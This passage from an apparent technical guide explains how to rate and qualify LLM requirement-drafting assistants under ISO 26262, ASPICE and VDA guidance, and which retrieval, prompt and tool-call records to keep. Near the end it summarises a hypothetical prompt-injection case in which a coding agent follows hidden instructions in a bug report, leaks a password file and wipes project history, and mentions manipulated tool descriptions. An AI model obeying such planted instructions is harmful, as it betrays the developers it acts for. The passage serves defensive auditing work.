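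The TCL is assigned to each use of a tool, so one tool can have several. *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)* (Guo, 2022) gives the example of a simulator. It is TI1 if engineers only use it for a quick check before they test on real hardware, but TI2 if it replaces some of the hardware tests, since a faulty simulator could then hide a fault in the product.

### One assistant, two ratings

Before rating an assistant, a company has to decide what the tool includes. If the tool is only the LLM, nothing malfunctioned in the REQ-217 case, because the model copied 150 ms correctly. If the tool also includes the index, the search and the prompt, the outdated limit was an erroneous output. The wider definition fits the method better. *ISO 26262*, a paper by Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues that shares its main title with the standard, uses "tool error" for any wrong behaviour in a given use,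 whatever its cause.

The first example is an engineer who asks the assistant what a clause of ISO 26262 requires. An engineer who believes a wrong answer may skip a required test, so the company would have a weak case for TI1, even though the answer doesn't go into any work product. It is safer to assume TI2 and make engineers read the clause itself before acting on the answer. If they reliably do so, they will probably notice a wrong answer, which supports TD1 and therefore TCL1.

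Opening the cited clauses is a less effective check when the engineer has asked which clauses apply. If the assistant names two clauses and omits a third, the engineer will open those two and both will look right. The company would need another check, such as a complete list of applicable clauses that a safety manager maintains.

Drafting REQ-217 is TI2, because a wrong limit can pass from the requirement into code and tests. To find the TD, Slotosch and colleagues list the potential errors of each use, assign the available checks to each error and take the worst result. The following applies this method to the supplier's original process, with illustrative ratings.

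| Potential error | Check before release | TD |
|---|---|---|
| The wording is ambiguous or untestable | The reviewer applies the company's wording rules | TD1 |
| The number differs from the retrieved passage | The reviewer compares the two | TD1 |
| The passage comes from an outdated revision | None | TD3 |

Because this check is missing, this use is classified as TCL3. If the reviewer must also compare the limits with the current specification, opened directly in the document management system rather than through the assistant, the supplier can argue for TD1 and TCL1.

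A later timing test gives weaker protection. If engineers derive the test from REQ-217, it can't reveal the error. If they derive it from revision D, it catches software that exceeds 120 ms, but software that takes 110 ms passes, and the faulty requirement stays in the baseline until a later change slows the software down. TD2, and therefore TCL2, seems about right for that process.

Slotosch and colleagues tried this approach on an industrial chain of 37 tools with 136 uses. Under the existing process, 11 tools would have needed qualification. After the team added further checks and restrictions, most of which took little effort, only one did. The analysis took an average of two days per tool. The result shows how much the rating depends on the surrounding process. However, the paper covers conventional development tools, and its lead author co-founded Validas. Engineers also understand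 the typical failures of compilers much better than those of LLMs.

A check only helps if it doesn't share the tool's weaknesses. Slotosch and colleagues warn that two compilers may contain the same bought-in component and make the same mistake. Zinovyeva and colleagues see a similar risk when the model that writes code and the model that checks it come from the same family. For REQ-217, even an unrelated model would be useless as a checker if it searched the same index, because it would also find revision C.

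Otten and colleagues propose a simpler rating for LLMs in engineering, which combines the model's autonomy with the impact of its errors. They rate a requirements checker as low risk because a user must approve every change it proposes, so deviations "are detected immediately". They give automated requirement generation as an example of medium risk. But approval isn't enough, since a reviewer also approved REQ-217. Under ISO 26262, the company has to judge how likely the reviewer is to notice a particular error, which is harder than confirming that there is a reviewer.

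### Whether logging changes the rating

Logging alone doesn't change the TCL, because a log can't help anyone detect errors before release if nobody reads it until afterward. The trace of REQ-217 shows revision C as soon as the software writes the trace, but the limit stays at 150 ms until somebody compares that revision with the one in force.

Slotosch and colleagues count a log as a check in one case, which they call "Logfile Inspection". The software writes every compiler call to a file, and the user detects errors by inspecting the file for wrong settings. An assistant's records could work the same way if the review screen showed the revision of each source next to the revision in force, and the reviewer had to confirm that they matched before accepting the draft.

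That screen would then need its own rating. If a stale list made it show revision C as current, the reviewer would accept the wrong limit with more confidence than before, so the software behind the screen is TI2. A logger that only stores data for later debugging can stay at TI1.

Records of past reviews also support the claim that reviewers catch errors. ISO 26262 sets no numerical threshold for TD1, so an assessor may well ask what evidence supports a TD1 rating. The number of accepted drafts is weak evidence, since a thousand acceptances without a correction could mean that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were careless.

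The company can learn more by planting errors. Suppose the supplier inserts outdated limits into 60 drafts without telling the reviewers, and they catch all 60. If reviewers miss such errors with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 4.9%. The supplier can then claim with 95% confidence that its reviewers miss fewer than about one in twenty outdated limits, if the planted errors resemble real ones. This figure does not apply to other kinds of error, and the supplier must ensure that no planted error reaches a baseline.

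If the tool does need qualification, an audit trail can directly support the method called increased confidence from use. That method requires systematic data on the tool's earlier errors, which the supplier would have if its audit trail linked each accepted draft to any later correction.

### Varying outputs and silent updates

A hosted LLM is hard to qualify because its answers vary and its provider can update it without notice. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive. It proposes adapting the standards, for example by requiring engineers to monitor how certain the model is while it generates code. Monitoring certainty wouldn't have helped with REQ-217, because a model can be quite certain, and right, that passage 2 gives a limit of 150 ms.

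The paper also describes qualification as the job of a regulatory body, whereas under ISO 26262 the company evaluates its own tools and can avoid qualification by keeping a use at TCL1. Variation between drafts matters less if independent checks cover every draft, but those checks must also work when the model changes. Reviewers who caught the old model's clumsy mistakes may miss its successor's more fluent ones, so the company should repeat tests such as the planted errors after a significant update.

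A company can also leave the assistant unqualified and qualify the program that checks its output. A conventional program could check every number and document revision in a draft against the document management system, and it would give the same result each time. Validas recommends a similar approach for building AI systems. It often rates training tools TCL1 because later checks catch their errors, but it wants companies to qualify the tools that do the checking.

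An automated checker only finds errors that somebody has defined in advance. Zinovyeva and colleagues used pattern-based checkers to compare C code generated by language models with AUMOVIO's production code. The engineers' code had an average of 2.45 coding-rule violations per function, and the models' code had between 1.22 and 1.80. But code scores better on these checkers when it contains local safeguards, such as testing a pointer before using it. The models add these safeguards everywhere, while engineers leave them out when another part of the program already guarantees the condition. The models' better score is therefore no evidence that their code was safer.

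Running a fixed model on the company's own computers prevents silent updates. The company can then validate that version by repeating each test case many times and reporting the failure rate. ISO 26262 doesn't specify an acceptable rate, so the company would have to justify one. At ASIL C or D, it would be unwise to skip review.

### Automotive SPICE and AUMOVIO's guidance

Automotive SPICE (ASPICE) is a model for assessing how well a supplier's development processes work. Assessors examine evidence from a project and rate each process from capability level 0 (incomplete) upwards. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) dates the current version, 4.0, to November 2023 and notes that it added machine-learning processes. These cover models that a team develops for a product, so they don't apply to an assistant that the team only uses.

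ASPICE requires two-way traceability. An assessor should be able to start from a system requirement and find the software requirements, design, code and tests that follow from it, or start from a test and work back. REQ-217 therefore needs links to the higher-level requirement and its own tests, and to the interface specification if that is part of the system architecture. ASPICE doesn't require a link to the prompt. The linked items must also be consistent, which gives the supplier another chance to discover that revision D specifies 120 ms.

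The supplier AUMOVIO, whose coding assistant appeared earlier, has published more specific advice. In webinar slides of 8 December 2025, Freitas and Pullabhotla (2025), in *AI & ASPICE*, recommend documenting these details of AI-generated work:

- the tool, its version and its configuration
- the prompt and the input data
- who initiated the generation and who reviewed the result
- timestamps

The slides also advise companies to store the outputs under version control, link them to earlier work products and give each an owner and a status. This advice comes from a consultancy and is not part of ASPICE, but it is derived from existing rules that evidence must be objective, stable and verifiable.

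The list would help with REQ-217 only if the supplier counts the retrieved passages and their revisions as input data, because a record of the engineer's question alone would leave out revision C. The list includes the reviewer's name but not what the reviewer checked, which the supplier needs to know for its TD rating.

Freitas and Pullabhotla don't accept text that varies between runs as stable evidence if it wasn't saved and can't be reproduced. In one place they expect the same input and tool version to give the same output. Elsewhere they would accept a demonstration that the process is under control, which is more realistic for an LLM. They also doubt arrangements in which one AI agent writes a design, another reviews it and a developer merely "observes", because it is unclear what observing involves.

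Assessors don't yet have common rules for such cases. iNTACS, the body that certifies ASPICE assessors, has set up a working group called SPICE4AI to develop them. *Introduction to SPICE4AI WG* (Elzant, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from assistants whose suggestions engineers accept or reject to self-organising teams of agents. Drafting REQ-217 belongs mostly to the lowest level. But the assistant chose its own database queries, which is closer to the next level, where people review only the results and not the steps that led to them.

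Elzant, who heads the group, argues that with AI "every run is effectively a new version", so checking a sample of results gives less confidence than it used to, and two assessors can disagree without either being wrong. The group planned to produce assessment guidelines, a library of use cases and white papers in 2026. It describes its work as aligned with ASPICE, not an extension of it. Until assessors share an approach, it would help a supplier to ask its assessor early what evidence will be acceptable.

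### The VDA volume of March 2026

The most detailed advice comes from the VDA, the German carmakers' and suppliers' association (not the VDE, the electrotechnical body mentioned earlier). The VDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Quality Management* (2026) is a non-binding recommendation that doesn't cover AI in vehicle functions or how to implement the AI Act.

Chapter 5 describes how to approve an AI system that a company has developed for a specific purpose. The company first assigns a risk class from AIQM-1 (low) to AIQM-3 (high) in each of seven areas: regulation, data protection, bias, transparency, financial risk, reputation and product characteristics. The highest of the seven classes applies to the whole project. Work on a product with ASIL C or D is AIQM-3, so if the emergency-braking function has one of those levels, the supplier's assistant is AIQM-3 even if every other risk is low.

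The company then works through 37 questions about the system, from its purpose to its maintenance, and the risk class determines which apply. Some are important for record-keeping. At AIQM-3, the company must track changes to its data and record which version of the system was in operation in each period. If the assistant's document index counts as data, these records would show whether revision D was available on the day the assistant drafted REQ-217.

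A negative answer doesn't automatically rule out the system, but the company is expected to assess the remaining risk and respond to it. VDA also acknowledges that companies can't meet the demand for reproducible training when they use generative AI, and calls for extra monitoring and testing instead.

Chapter 6 has two examples close to the uses rated above. One is a chatbot that answers questions about VDA's standards. It may answer only if it finds a valid source, and the company logs the question, the answer, an identifier for the source and the version of the rules that govern its answers. For REQ-217, the source identifier would have to include the revision. The other example is an AI system that reviews work products such as software requirements. The company saves each report with a timestamp, the system version and a release note from the responsible quality engineer, and tests the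 system on documents with known errors.

The same chapter sorts changes to the reviewing system into classes. An amended document of similar scope and format can be added without a new approval once two people have checked it. Replacing revision C with revision D would probably qualify. This is sensible because the system works as before, but the limit it finds still changes from 150 to 120 ms. The company therefore needs a record of every document update, not only those that require approval.

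Chapter 7 covers tools for building AI systems, such as training software, so it is less relevant to engineering assistants than its term "AI development tools" suggests. The method first identifies what could go wrong in a development task and multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. It then rates how far the tool contributes to the problem, using TI, TD and TCL. VDA says this TCL is a guide, not a formal rating under ISO 26262.

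In VDA's worked example, a fictitious tool records how a team trained its models. If the records are incomplete, nobody can later reproduce a model or prove how it was made. VDA scores this problem 9 × 5 × 7 = 315 and rates the tool TCL3, because the gaps may stay hidden until an audit. The tool gets only TCL1 for the risk that a system fails without a backup, since other software provides most of that protection. A company that relies on its assistant's audit trail as evidence should likewise test whether the logger records everything it is supposed to.

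### Cybersecurity, vehicle AI and the next edition

ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to manage tools that can affect a product's cybersecurity, but it has no counterpart to ISO 26262's tool confidence level (TCL). Like ISO 26262, it relies on configuration, change and documentation management, so a supplier that cites REQ-217 in a security argument can use the same records for both standards. Omnex expects the revised edition in the second quarter of 2029.

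ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the safety of AI inside road vehicles. Its guidance on tools covers only those used to build such AI, and it has no method for rating an assistant that drafts requirements. According to Validas, it lists properties that data should have, such as integrity and traceability, and follows ISO 26262 on tool confidence. Validas considers ISO/TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, a better fit. That report has separate classes for AI that makes decisions automatically during development and AI that only assists engineers. Validas concludes that companies can apply the tool-confidence rules of ISO 26262 to both classes.

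The third edition of ISO 26262 will probably keep those rules. The scope of the second working draft of Part 8 includes confidence in software tools, according to an entry in Albania's standards catalogue (ISO, 2026). Comments on that draft closed in March 2026. Omnex identifies gaps for the committees that include the validation of machine learning and driver monitoring, but not development assistants.

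Forecasts of when the third edition of ISO 26262 will be published differ. In January 2024, UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted 2027. Omnex now expects a draft to go to international vote in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The Serbian catalogue entry for Part 8 (ISO, 2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the start of the vote, a year earlier than Omnex expects, though this may have been only a planned date. The new edition is unlikely to affect REQ-217, which the reviewer accepts in March 2027, because the draft exempts systems already under development when the edition is published.

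## Recording what was retrieved

A retrieval record has to show what the search found, what it left out and what reached the model. None of the laws and standards above prescribes the record's fields. The fields below are good practice, and each helps answer a question an engineer or assessor may later ask.

### From the question to the prompt

Retrieval software usually goes through seven steps between the engineer's question and the finished prompt, although a simple assistant may skip some of them.

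| Step | What the software does | What to record | Later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Turns the question into a search query | Original and rewritten query; the rule or model that rewrote it | Did the search look for the right thing? |
| Access filter | Excludes documents that the engineer may not see or the project does not use | Filter rules, their version and the values applied | Did the filter hide the document? |
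| Search | Compares the query with the indexed passages | Index snapshot, embedding model and version, search settings | Was the document in the index at all? |
| Scoring | Rates how similar each candidate is to the query | Score and rank of every candidate; any minimum score | Was the missing passage a near miss? |
| Reranking | Reorders the candidates with a slower model | The reranker's version; new scores and ranks beside the old ones | Which step put the passage so low? |
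| Truncation | Cuts or drops passages to fit a length limit | The limit and how much of each passage remained | Did the model receive the whole passage? |
| Insertion | Adds the passages to the prompt | Order, labels and exact text | What did the model receive? |

Errors in query rewriting are easy to miss because every later step can still work correctly. "BCM" can stand for body control module or brake control module, and if the software expands it to the wrong one, the search returns good passages about the wrong device. When a language model rewrites the query, that is a separate inference and needs its own record.

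Some software applies the access filter after the search, so forbidden documents use up places in the candidate list and the engineer gets fewer passages than the settings suggest. A count of the removed candidates reveals this without naming the documents.

The search and the reranker should have separate entries, so that the audit trail shows where a passage dropped out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a separate record wherever one actor receives a defined input and produces something that another component uses, which would cover both steps. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which deals with the risk of relying on particular web sources, advises keeping a page's original rank whenever software acts on it. The record should also include rejected candidates, since an investigation may well be about a passage that never reached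 the prompt.

### Index snapshots and embedding models

An index snapshot is the exact state of the searchable document collection at a given time, with its own identifier. It matters because the same question can return different passages after somebody adds documents unrelated to it.

Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and recorded the top 50 results for each. Then they added about 1,980 documents and ran the same queries again. On average, about 80% of the original results were still in the top 50, in the same relative order, and new documents had replaced the rest. With one common type of index, the share that remained ranged from 64% to 92%, depending on the query.

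Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues searched the same 5,000 documents with three different models, any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. By contrast, repeated searches of an unchanged index with the same model could return identical results. The test documents came from a public web-search dataset, so the percentages may not hold for engineering specifications. But they suggest that the snapshot and the exact version of the embedding model should be among the first fields a company adds.

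A snapshot can be a manifest instead of a full copy. The manifest lists every indexed document with its revision, status and digest, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text changes. The manifest is small but can still show whether revision D was in the index. It should also name the software that extracted and split the documents, because a new splitting rule produces different passages from the same files.

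Rerunning the search may require a copy of the original index. Some fast search methods make random choices while building an index, so one rebuilt from the same documents may not return the same results. Keeping a manifest for every snapshot and a full copy of the index for each baseline is a reasonable compromise. The snapshot identifier must change with every addition or deletion, so a date isn't precise enough if engineers can add documents during the day.

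### Revision and validity status

File names are poor identifiers of retrieved passages. A supplier may overwrite revision C of its interface specification with revision D under the same name. A file name also doesn't show which part of a long document a passage came from.

The model generates the citations in its answer, so they may point to sources that don't support the sentences they accompany or omit passages that influenced the draft. Even an accurate citation of "Brake interface specification, section 4.3.2" wouldn't show whether the assistant had retrieved revision C or revision D.

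Each passage therefore needs a document identifier, a revision and a validity status. Ordinary similarity search does not favour the newer revision. If revisions C and D differ only in a few numbers, their passages will have nearly identical embeddings, and the outdated one may well rank higher. *VersionRAG* (2025) compares several retrieval methods and lists standard RAG as lacking both version awareness and change tracking. Its own method stores documents in a graph that records the source and version of every passage, so the software can answer from a chosen version.

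Marking a document as outdated is not enough if the search ignores the mark. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether, in five memory systems for AI agents, a record that the system has marked invalid can still determine what the agent does. It looks for a check that a record is still current when the software reads it. An engineering assistant could make this check by querying the document management system for a document's status during retrieval, instead of relying on a status copied weeks earlier during indexing. The audit record should then give the status, its source and the time of the check.

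It also helps to record when each revision came into force and when it entered the index. If revision D came into force on Monday but did not enter the index until Friday, the two dates explain why an answer on Wednesday relied on revision C.

A team maintaining an older vehicle type may be right to use a version of a regulation that would be wrong for a new type. UN Regulation No. 152, for example, has an original text and two later series of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists eight supplements to the original and seven to the 01 series. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, the 01 series brought new and enhanced requirements for pedestrian tests, phased in from May 2024. The first two digits of a vehicle's approval number identify the series that applied when the authority approved it.

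The 02 series is changing too. A draft European Commission act names it as the version for emergency braking in EU vehicle approval, and the UN's working party on automated vehicles sent a further supplement to a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Spanish edition in the EU's Official Journal, the United Nations' *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes amendments only through Supplement 3 of that series. According to a note at the top, readers must check the regulation's status in a separate UNECE document. For such a text, a status of "applies to this project, checked against the UNECE status document on 1 March" is more useful to an assessor than "valid", which is too vague.

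### Keeping clause numbers and cross-references

Even the right revision can mislead if the software splits it badly. In the original text of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), paragraph 5.2.1.2 requires a braking demand of at least 5.0 m/s² and refers to paragraphs 6.4 and 6.5 for the test. Paragraph 5.2.1.4 limits the car's speed relative to the other vehicle at impact, but the limits are in "the following table", which a bad split could separate from the paragraph.

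For a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 42 km/h, that table allows an impact speed of up to 10 km/h laden and 0 km/h unladen. The next table, for light goods vehicles, allows 0 to 25 km/h in the same situation, depending on the load and the vehicle's geometry. A passage containing only the row that begins with "42" could come from either table, and a reader can't interpret its numbers without the headings.

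Each retrieved passage has to keep its clause number, but the number identifies the passage only together with the document and revision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group deleted paragraphs 6.5.2 and 6.6.2 while drafting the regulation because the general requirements already covered them. A later reader who looked up either number could find that the paragraph no longer exists.

Zolfaghari and colleagues designed RegulaRAG for such documents. It converts the PDF to text, keeps the paragraph numbers as stable identifiers and rejoins tables split by a page break. It then divides the text into passages and follows the references in each one to other paragraphs and tables, including references within those, up to 50 items. The search compares the query with each passage together with everything it refers to, so a search for impact speeds can find paragraph 5.2.1.4 through the table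 it cites. Before adding the results to the prompt, RegulaRAG removes duplicates and puts the passages back in the order of the regulation.

RegulaRAG was tested with three language models on 59 emergency-braking scenarios from Regulation 152. The main measure was the mean F1 score over three types of scenario minus the standard deviation, which penalises uneven results. F1 combines the share of generated scenarios that were correct with the share of required scenarios that the model produced. RegulaRAG averaged 82.99 across the models. Giving the models no regulation text came second with 57.94, and plain retrieval, which used the same embedding model but ignored cross-references, scored 8.88.

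The low score for plain retrieval suggests that incomplete passages can be worse than none. In the second-place setup, GPT-4o had no text from the regulation but still achieved a perfect F1 score on the pedestrian scenarios, presumably because it had learned the public regulation in training. This matters for record-keeping because a correct answer doesn't prove that the search supplied the evidence for it. An internal limit such as the 120 ms in revision D would not normally be in the training data, so the model couldn't make up for a failed search in the same way.

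RegulaRAG did not score highest in every comparison. With the model DeepSeek-chat, a combination of keyword and embedding search scored 90.04 against RegulaRAG's 87.90. When Zolfaghari and colleagues expanded the collection from one regulation to eight, RegulaRAG's F1 score fell to 82.35%. HippoRAG, which uses a language model to build a graph of the documents' contents, stayed between 97% and 100%, but it used nearly 500,000 tokens (word fragments) on the full collection, while RegulaRAG used between 14,000 and 25,000. Petrovic and Knoll describe RegulaRAG as robust when the collection grows, which seems generous given that decline. Each configuration also ran only once, and the settings had been tuned for RegulaRAG.

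When the software follows references, some text reaches the model only because another passage refers to it. The record should show which passage referred to it and whether the software reached its limit before following every reference. It should also include both the search rank and the position in the prompt, because the two can differ once the software restores the document's order. Petrovic and Knoll report that newer versions of RegulaRAG handle collections in which several documents reuse the same clause numbers, and decline to answer when the retrieved evidence is insufficient. The record should include these refusals too, since the engineer may go on to write the requirement without the assistant.

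### Storing the text or a reference to it

The software can store the text of each passage or only a reference, such as "passage 4127 in the braking index". References take up little space and don't create more copies of confidential documents. But when the supplier re-indexes its collection with a different splitting rule, passage 4127 may contain something else or no longer exist. Adding a digest would reveal the change but wouldn't let anyone recover the old text.

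*ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, can log the question, the final prompt, the answer, the model names, and both the identifiers and the full text of the retrieved passages. Because the text is stored, an engineer can read exactly what the model received, even after the index has changed. The listed fields don't include scores or rejected candidates, so an engineer couldn't tell from this log why a better passage was missing.

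Storage space is rarely a good reason to omit the text of retrieved passages. If each request has 32 candidate passages of 2,000 characters, they take up about 64 kilobytes. At 1,000 requests a day, that is about 16 gigabytes in a working year, and less if the software stores each distinct passage once and refers to it by its digest.

Licences are a more serious obstacle. ISO standards are copyrighted, and a company's licence may not allow it to copy passages into a log that many employees can read. Carmakers may also restrict where a supplier keeps their specifications. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that retrieved documents can be too large, sensitive or changeable to store in full, and recommends distinguishing evidence that a policy withheld from evidence that the system never captured. Without that distinction, an assessor who finds an empty field can't tell whether to request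 access or conclude that the logging failed.

A sensible default is to store the full text of passages that reached the model, and a reference and digest for the rejected candidates. For a licensed standard, the supplier can store the edition, clause number and digest instead of the full text, as long as it archives that edition and the software that extracted the text. Otherwise, even a change in how the software handles line breaks could produce a different digest from the same page.

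### What hosted platforms supply

Many companies use a cloud platform's retrieval service instead of building their own. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined what four vendors offered, based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026. Amazon's Bedrock Knowledge Bases returned a source address with each retrieved document. OpenAI's search tools also labelled results with their sources, while Anthropic and Google offered citations with the generated text.

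Ansari rated retrieval logging as "currently deployable", meaning only that its technical basis is commercially available. Models generated the citations, and no vendor offered cryptographic proof of where retrieved content came from. Ansari's definition of retrieval logging covers the retrieved documents, the content passed to the model and the citations, but not revisions, index snapshots or rejected candidates. A platform could therefore meet the definition without showing whether revision D was in the index.

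Common logging formats have similar gaps. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting traces from software, defines a span for retrieval in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, but makes the query text and the list of retrieved documents optional. If a company turns the list on, each document should have at least an identifier and a score. The conventions have no standard field for a document's revision, validity status or digest. They leave out content by default because it is often large or sensitive, which is reasonable for monitoring a service but unsuitable for an audit trail. The conventions were still in development, and OpenTelemetry has since moved them to a separate repository, so a company should record which version it used.

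A supplier that uses hosted retrieval can partly make up for missing retrieval records by logging every upload and deletion with the document's revision and digest. The resulting manifest shows what should have been in the index, but not the scores or candidates that the platform doesn't return. For safety-related work, it may be better to run the search in-house and send only the finished prompt to a hosted model.

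### The retrieval record for REQ-217

The supplier in the running example runs its own search. Its record begins with the fields that apply to the whole retrieval. The names and values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Trace and time | TR-88213, 9 March 2027, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Original query | Draft a requirement limiting the delay from the AEB brake decision to the brake controller |
| Rewritten query | automated emergency braking latency delay brake decision brake command brake controller limit |
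| Rewriting method | Company glossary, version 12; no language model |
| Access filter | Braking project, shared standards and closed projects; rule set 8, applied before the search |
| Index snapshot | IDX-1184, with manifest |
| Embedding model | embed-a, version 2.1 |
| Search and reranking | 32 candidates; rerank-b, version 1.4, keeps 5 |
| Rejected candidates | 27, in list CL-88213 |

The second part covers the five passages in their final order. The software also stores each passage's text under its digest, which is shortened here.

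| Final rank | Document and revision | Clause | Status in index | Search rank (score) | Reached the model | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UN Regulation No. 152, 02 series, Supplement 3 | 6.4 | In force | 6 (0.71) | In full | 5be0… |
| 2 | Brake interface specification, **revision C** | 4.3.2 | Released | 1 (0.83) | In full | a41f… |
| 3 | Hazard analysis of emergency braking, revision 6 | SG-03 | Released | 8 (0.69) | In full | 09c7… |
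| 4 | Requirements guideline, revision 9 | 2.1 | Released | 21 (0.58) | In full | e2d8… |
| 5 | Requirements of an earlier vehicle project, revision 2 | R-088 | Archived | 4 (0.74) | In full | 7713… |

The second row shows that the 150 ms limit from revision C was available to the model, but not that the model used it. "Released" is misleading because the software copied it from the index without checking it against the document management system. The same applies to "in force" in the first row, since the regulation may have changed after Supplement 3.

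An engineer can also use the record to find out why revision D did not reach the model. If the manifest of IDX-1184 doesn't list revision D, the fault is in how the supplier updates its index. If the manifest lists it but the 27 rejected candidates don't include it, the engineer should examine the filter and the search. If revision D is among the rejected candidates, the reranker placed it too low. The results of the assistant's two database queries are not in this record, because the model requested them later through tool calls.

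## Recording prompts, model calls and tool calls

The retrieval record shows which five passages were available to the model when the engineer asked for REQ-217. Finding out what happened next requires the complete input, settings and outcome of each model call, and every tool call in between. As with the retrieval fields, recording these is good practice but not obligatory.

### What the model received

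The engineer typed 15 words, but the model's first input was 4,310 tokens long because the assistant's software had added text from several other sources to the question.

| Part of the input | Where it comes from | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The team that runs the assistant | Text and version |
| Tool descriptions | The developers of each tool | Text and version of each |
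| Conversation history | Earlier messages in the same chat | Messages included, and any that the software dropped or summarised |
| Retrieved passages | The search | Text and order, linked to the retrieval record |
| Question | The engineer | Exact text |
| Earlier tool calls and results | Previous inferences in the same trace | Exact text as the model received it |

The question alone isn't enough to reconstruct the model's input, because the other parts change independently of it. If the engineer had written "we have 150 ms for this step" earlier in the chat, the model could have taken the limit from there, and someone who investigated only passage 2 could miss the source. In long conversations, some assistants replace the oldest messages with a summary generated by a separate model call, which may omit a number or a condition.

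A prompt template is a standard text with gaps that the software fills for each request, and it usually fixes the order of the parts. The company should record both the template's version and the finished input. With the version, an engineer can find every requirement that a faulty template helped to produce. The finished input is the only proof of what the model received for a given request. Suppose the supplier discovers the error in REQ-217 and adds an instruction to the template to name the document revision beside every number. An assessor who later sees only the new template will wonder why the earlier output does not follow that instruction.

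The assistant may shorten the input before sending it to the model, or the logging software may shorten its own copy afterwards. OpenTelemetry's tracing conventions require logged messages to be in the order the model received them, but let the logging software filter or truncate them. A shortened log entry could therefore make it look as if the model never received passage 2. The record needs separate marks for text the assistant cut and text missing only from the log.

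With a hosted model, the vendor finishes assembling the prompt and may add its own text. The company can't see or store that text, but it can store the exact request it sent. It can then check the request's token count against the vendor's count of input tokens. If the stored request comes to 3,800 tokens and the vendor counted 4,310, either the log is incomplete or something was added after the request was sent.

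### The model call

OpenTelemetry warns that the recorded provider may not be the one that ran the model, because many vendors offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's. The server's address and the name of the model that produced the response help identify the actual provider.

Both the requested model name and the name in the response are worth recording. An assistant often requests a general name, such as "gpt-4" in OpenTelemetry's example, and the response gives a dated version, such as "gpt-4-0613". The general name can later point to a different version, so the requested name alone doesn't identify the model.

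Sampling settings control how the model chooses each next token. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely token, while at a higher temperature it picks others more often. Top-k and top-p limit the choice to the most likely tokens. If the assistant doesn't set a value, the provider's default applies, so the record should show "not set" instead of an empty field. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that starts the random choices from the same point. According to OpenTelemetry, requests with the same seed are only "more likely to return same result", so a seed is useful for debugging but doesn't guarantee an identical answer.

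The stop reason shows whether the model finished or reached its length limit. This matters because a truncated requirement can still read as complete. "The brake command shall arrive within 150 ms" is a grammatical sentence even if the limit cut off "unless the battery voltage is below 9 V".

Each failed attempt also needs its own entry. After an error, the assistant may send the same request again, shorten it, or switch to another model. If the log includes only the successful attempt, the engineer may see an answer from an unexpected model and not know why the assistant switched.

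### Tool calls

A tool call's record should include both the arguments the model generated and those the software used, since the software may correct a date format or add a project filter.

Tools also change, so the record should include the tool's version and the description that the model read. For example, a new version of a database query tool might leave out archived requirements by default, and the same arguments would then return fewer results. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 50 papers, mostly on the security of AI agents. They point out that independent parties may write and operate the tools that models use through the widely used Model Context Protocol (MCP), and that manipulated descriptions can induce unsafe behaviour. A supplier that uses outside tools can't assume that their descriptions have stayed the same.

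Chen and colleagues also describe a hypothetical scenario in which a coding agent reads a bug report that contains hidden instructions, then leaks a password file and destroys the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so the log shows only apparently ordinary tool calls. To understand them, an investigator also needs the text that the model had read before each call and the permissions under which the call ran. An engineering assistant that reads documents from many companies is exposed to the same kind of attack.

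The identity field should name both the assistant's own account and the engineer for whom it acted. If the assistant borrows the engineer's login, nobody can later distinguish the engineer's queries from the model's. The permission should be recorded even for harmless queries, because an empty search result may mean either that no such requirement exists or that the account wasn't allowed to see it.

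Calls that read and calls that write need different records:

| | Call that reads | Call that writes |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Search the requirements database | Save a draft requirement |
| State of the other system | The version it was in when it answered | The affected item before and after |
| Approval | Usually covered by a general permission | Who approved it, when, and the exact arguments they saw |
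| Retry after a timeout | Normally harmless | May repeat the change |
| Undoing it | Not needed | How to reverse the change, if possible |

An approval covers only what the person saw. If an engineer approves a draft with a limit of 120 ms and the model revises it before the software saves it, the log could show an approved call with an unapproved limit. The software can prevent this by comparing the call's arguments with the approved ones before executing it. Timeouts are another common problem with writes, because the database may have saved the requirement before the connection failed, and a retry then creates a duplicate. A unique request number lets the database recognise the retry and avoid the duplicate, and the log should contain that number.

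The company should classify tools by what they can change, not by their names. A function called "run_test" might just read a result, or it might load new software onto a test bench that another team is using.

The log should also record refused calls. If the document management system had rejected a request for the current interface specification, the model might have continued with revision C and drafted the same requirement. The draft would not show the refusal, but an engineer who saw it in the log could fix the cause in minutes by correcting a permission.

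### Reasoning text

Many current models write intermediate reasoning before they answer. Depending on the vendor, the customer receives all of it, a summary, or just a count of the tokens used. The log should keep whatever arrives and label any reasoning text as complete or summarized.

Engineers can use this text when debugging to decide where to look first. If the model wrote "the interface specification gives 150 ms", an engineer would open passage 2 before the other four. The text can also reveal a doubt that the answer left out. For example, a model might note that the specification could be outdated but then draft the requirement without a warning. The supplier should then change the instructions so that such doubts reach the reviewer.

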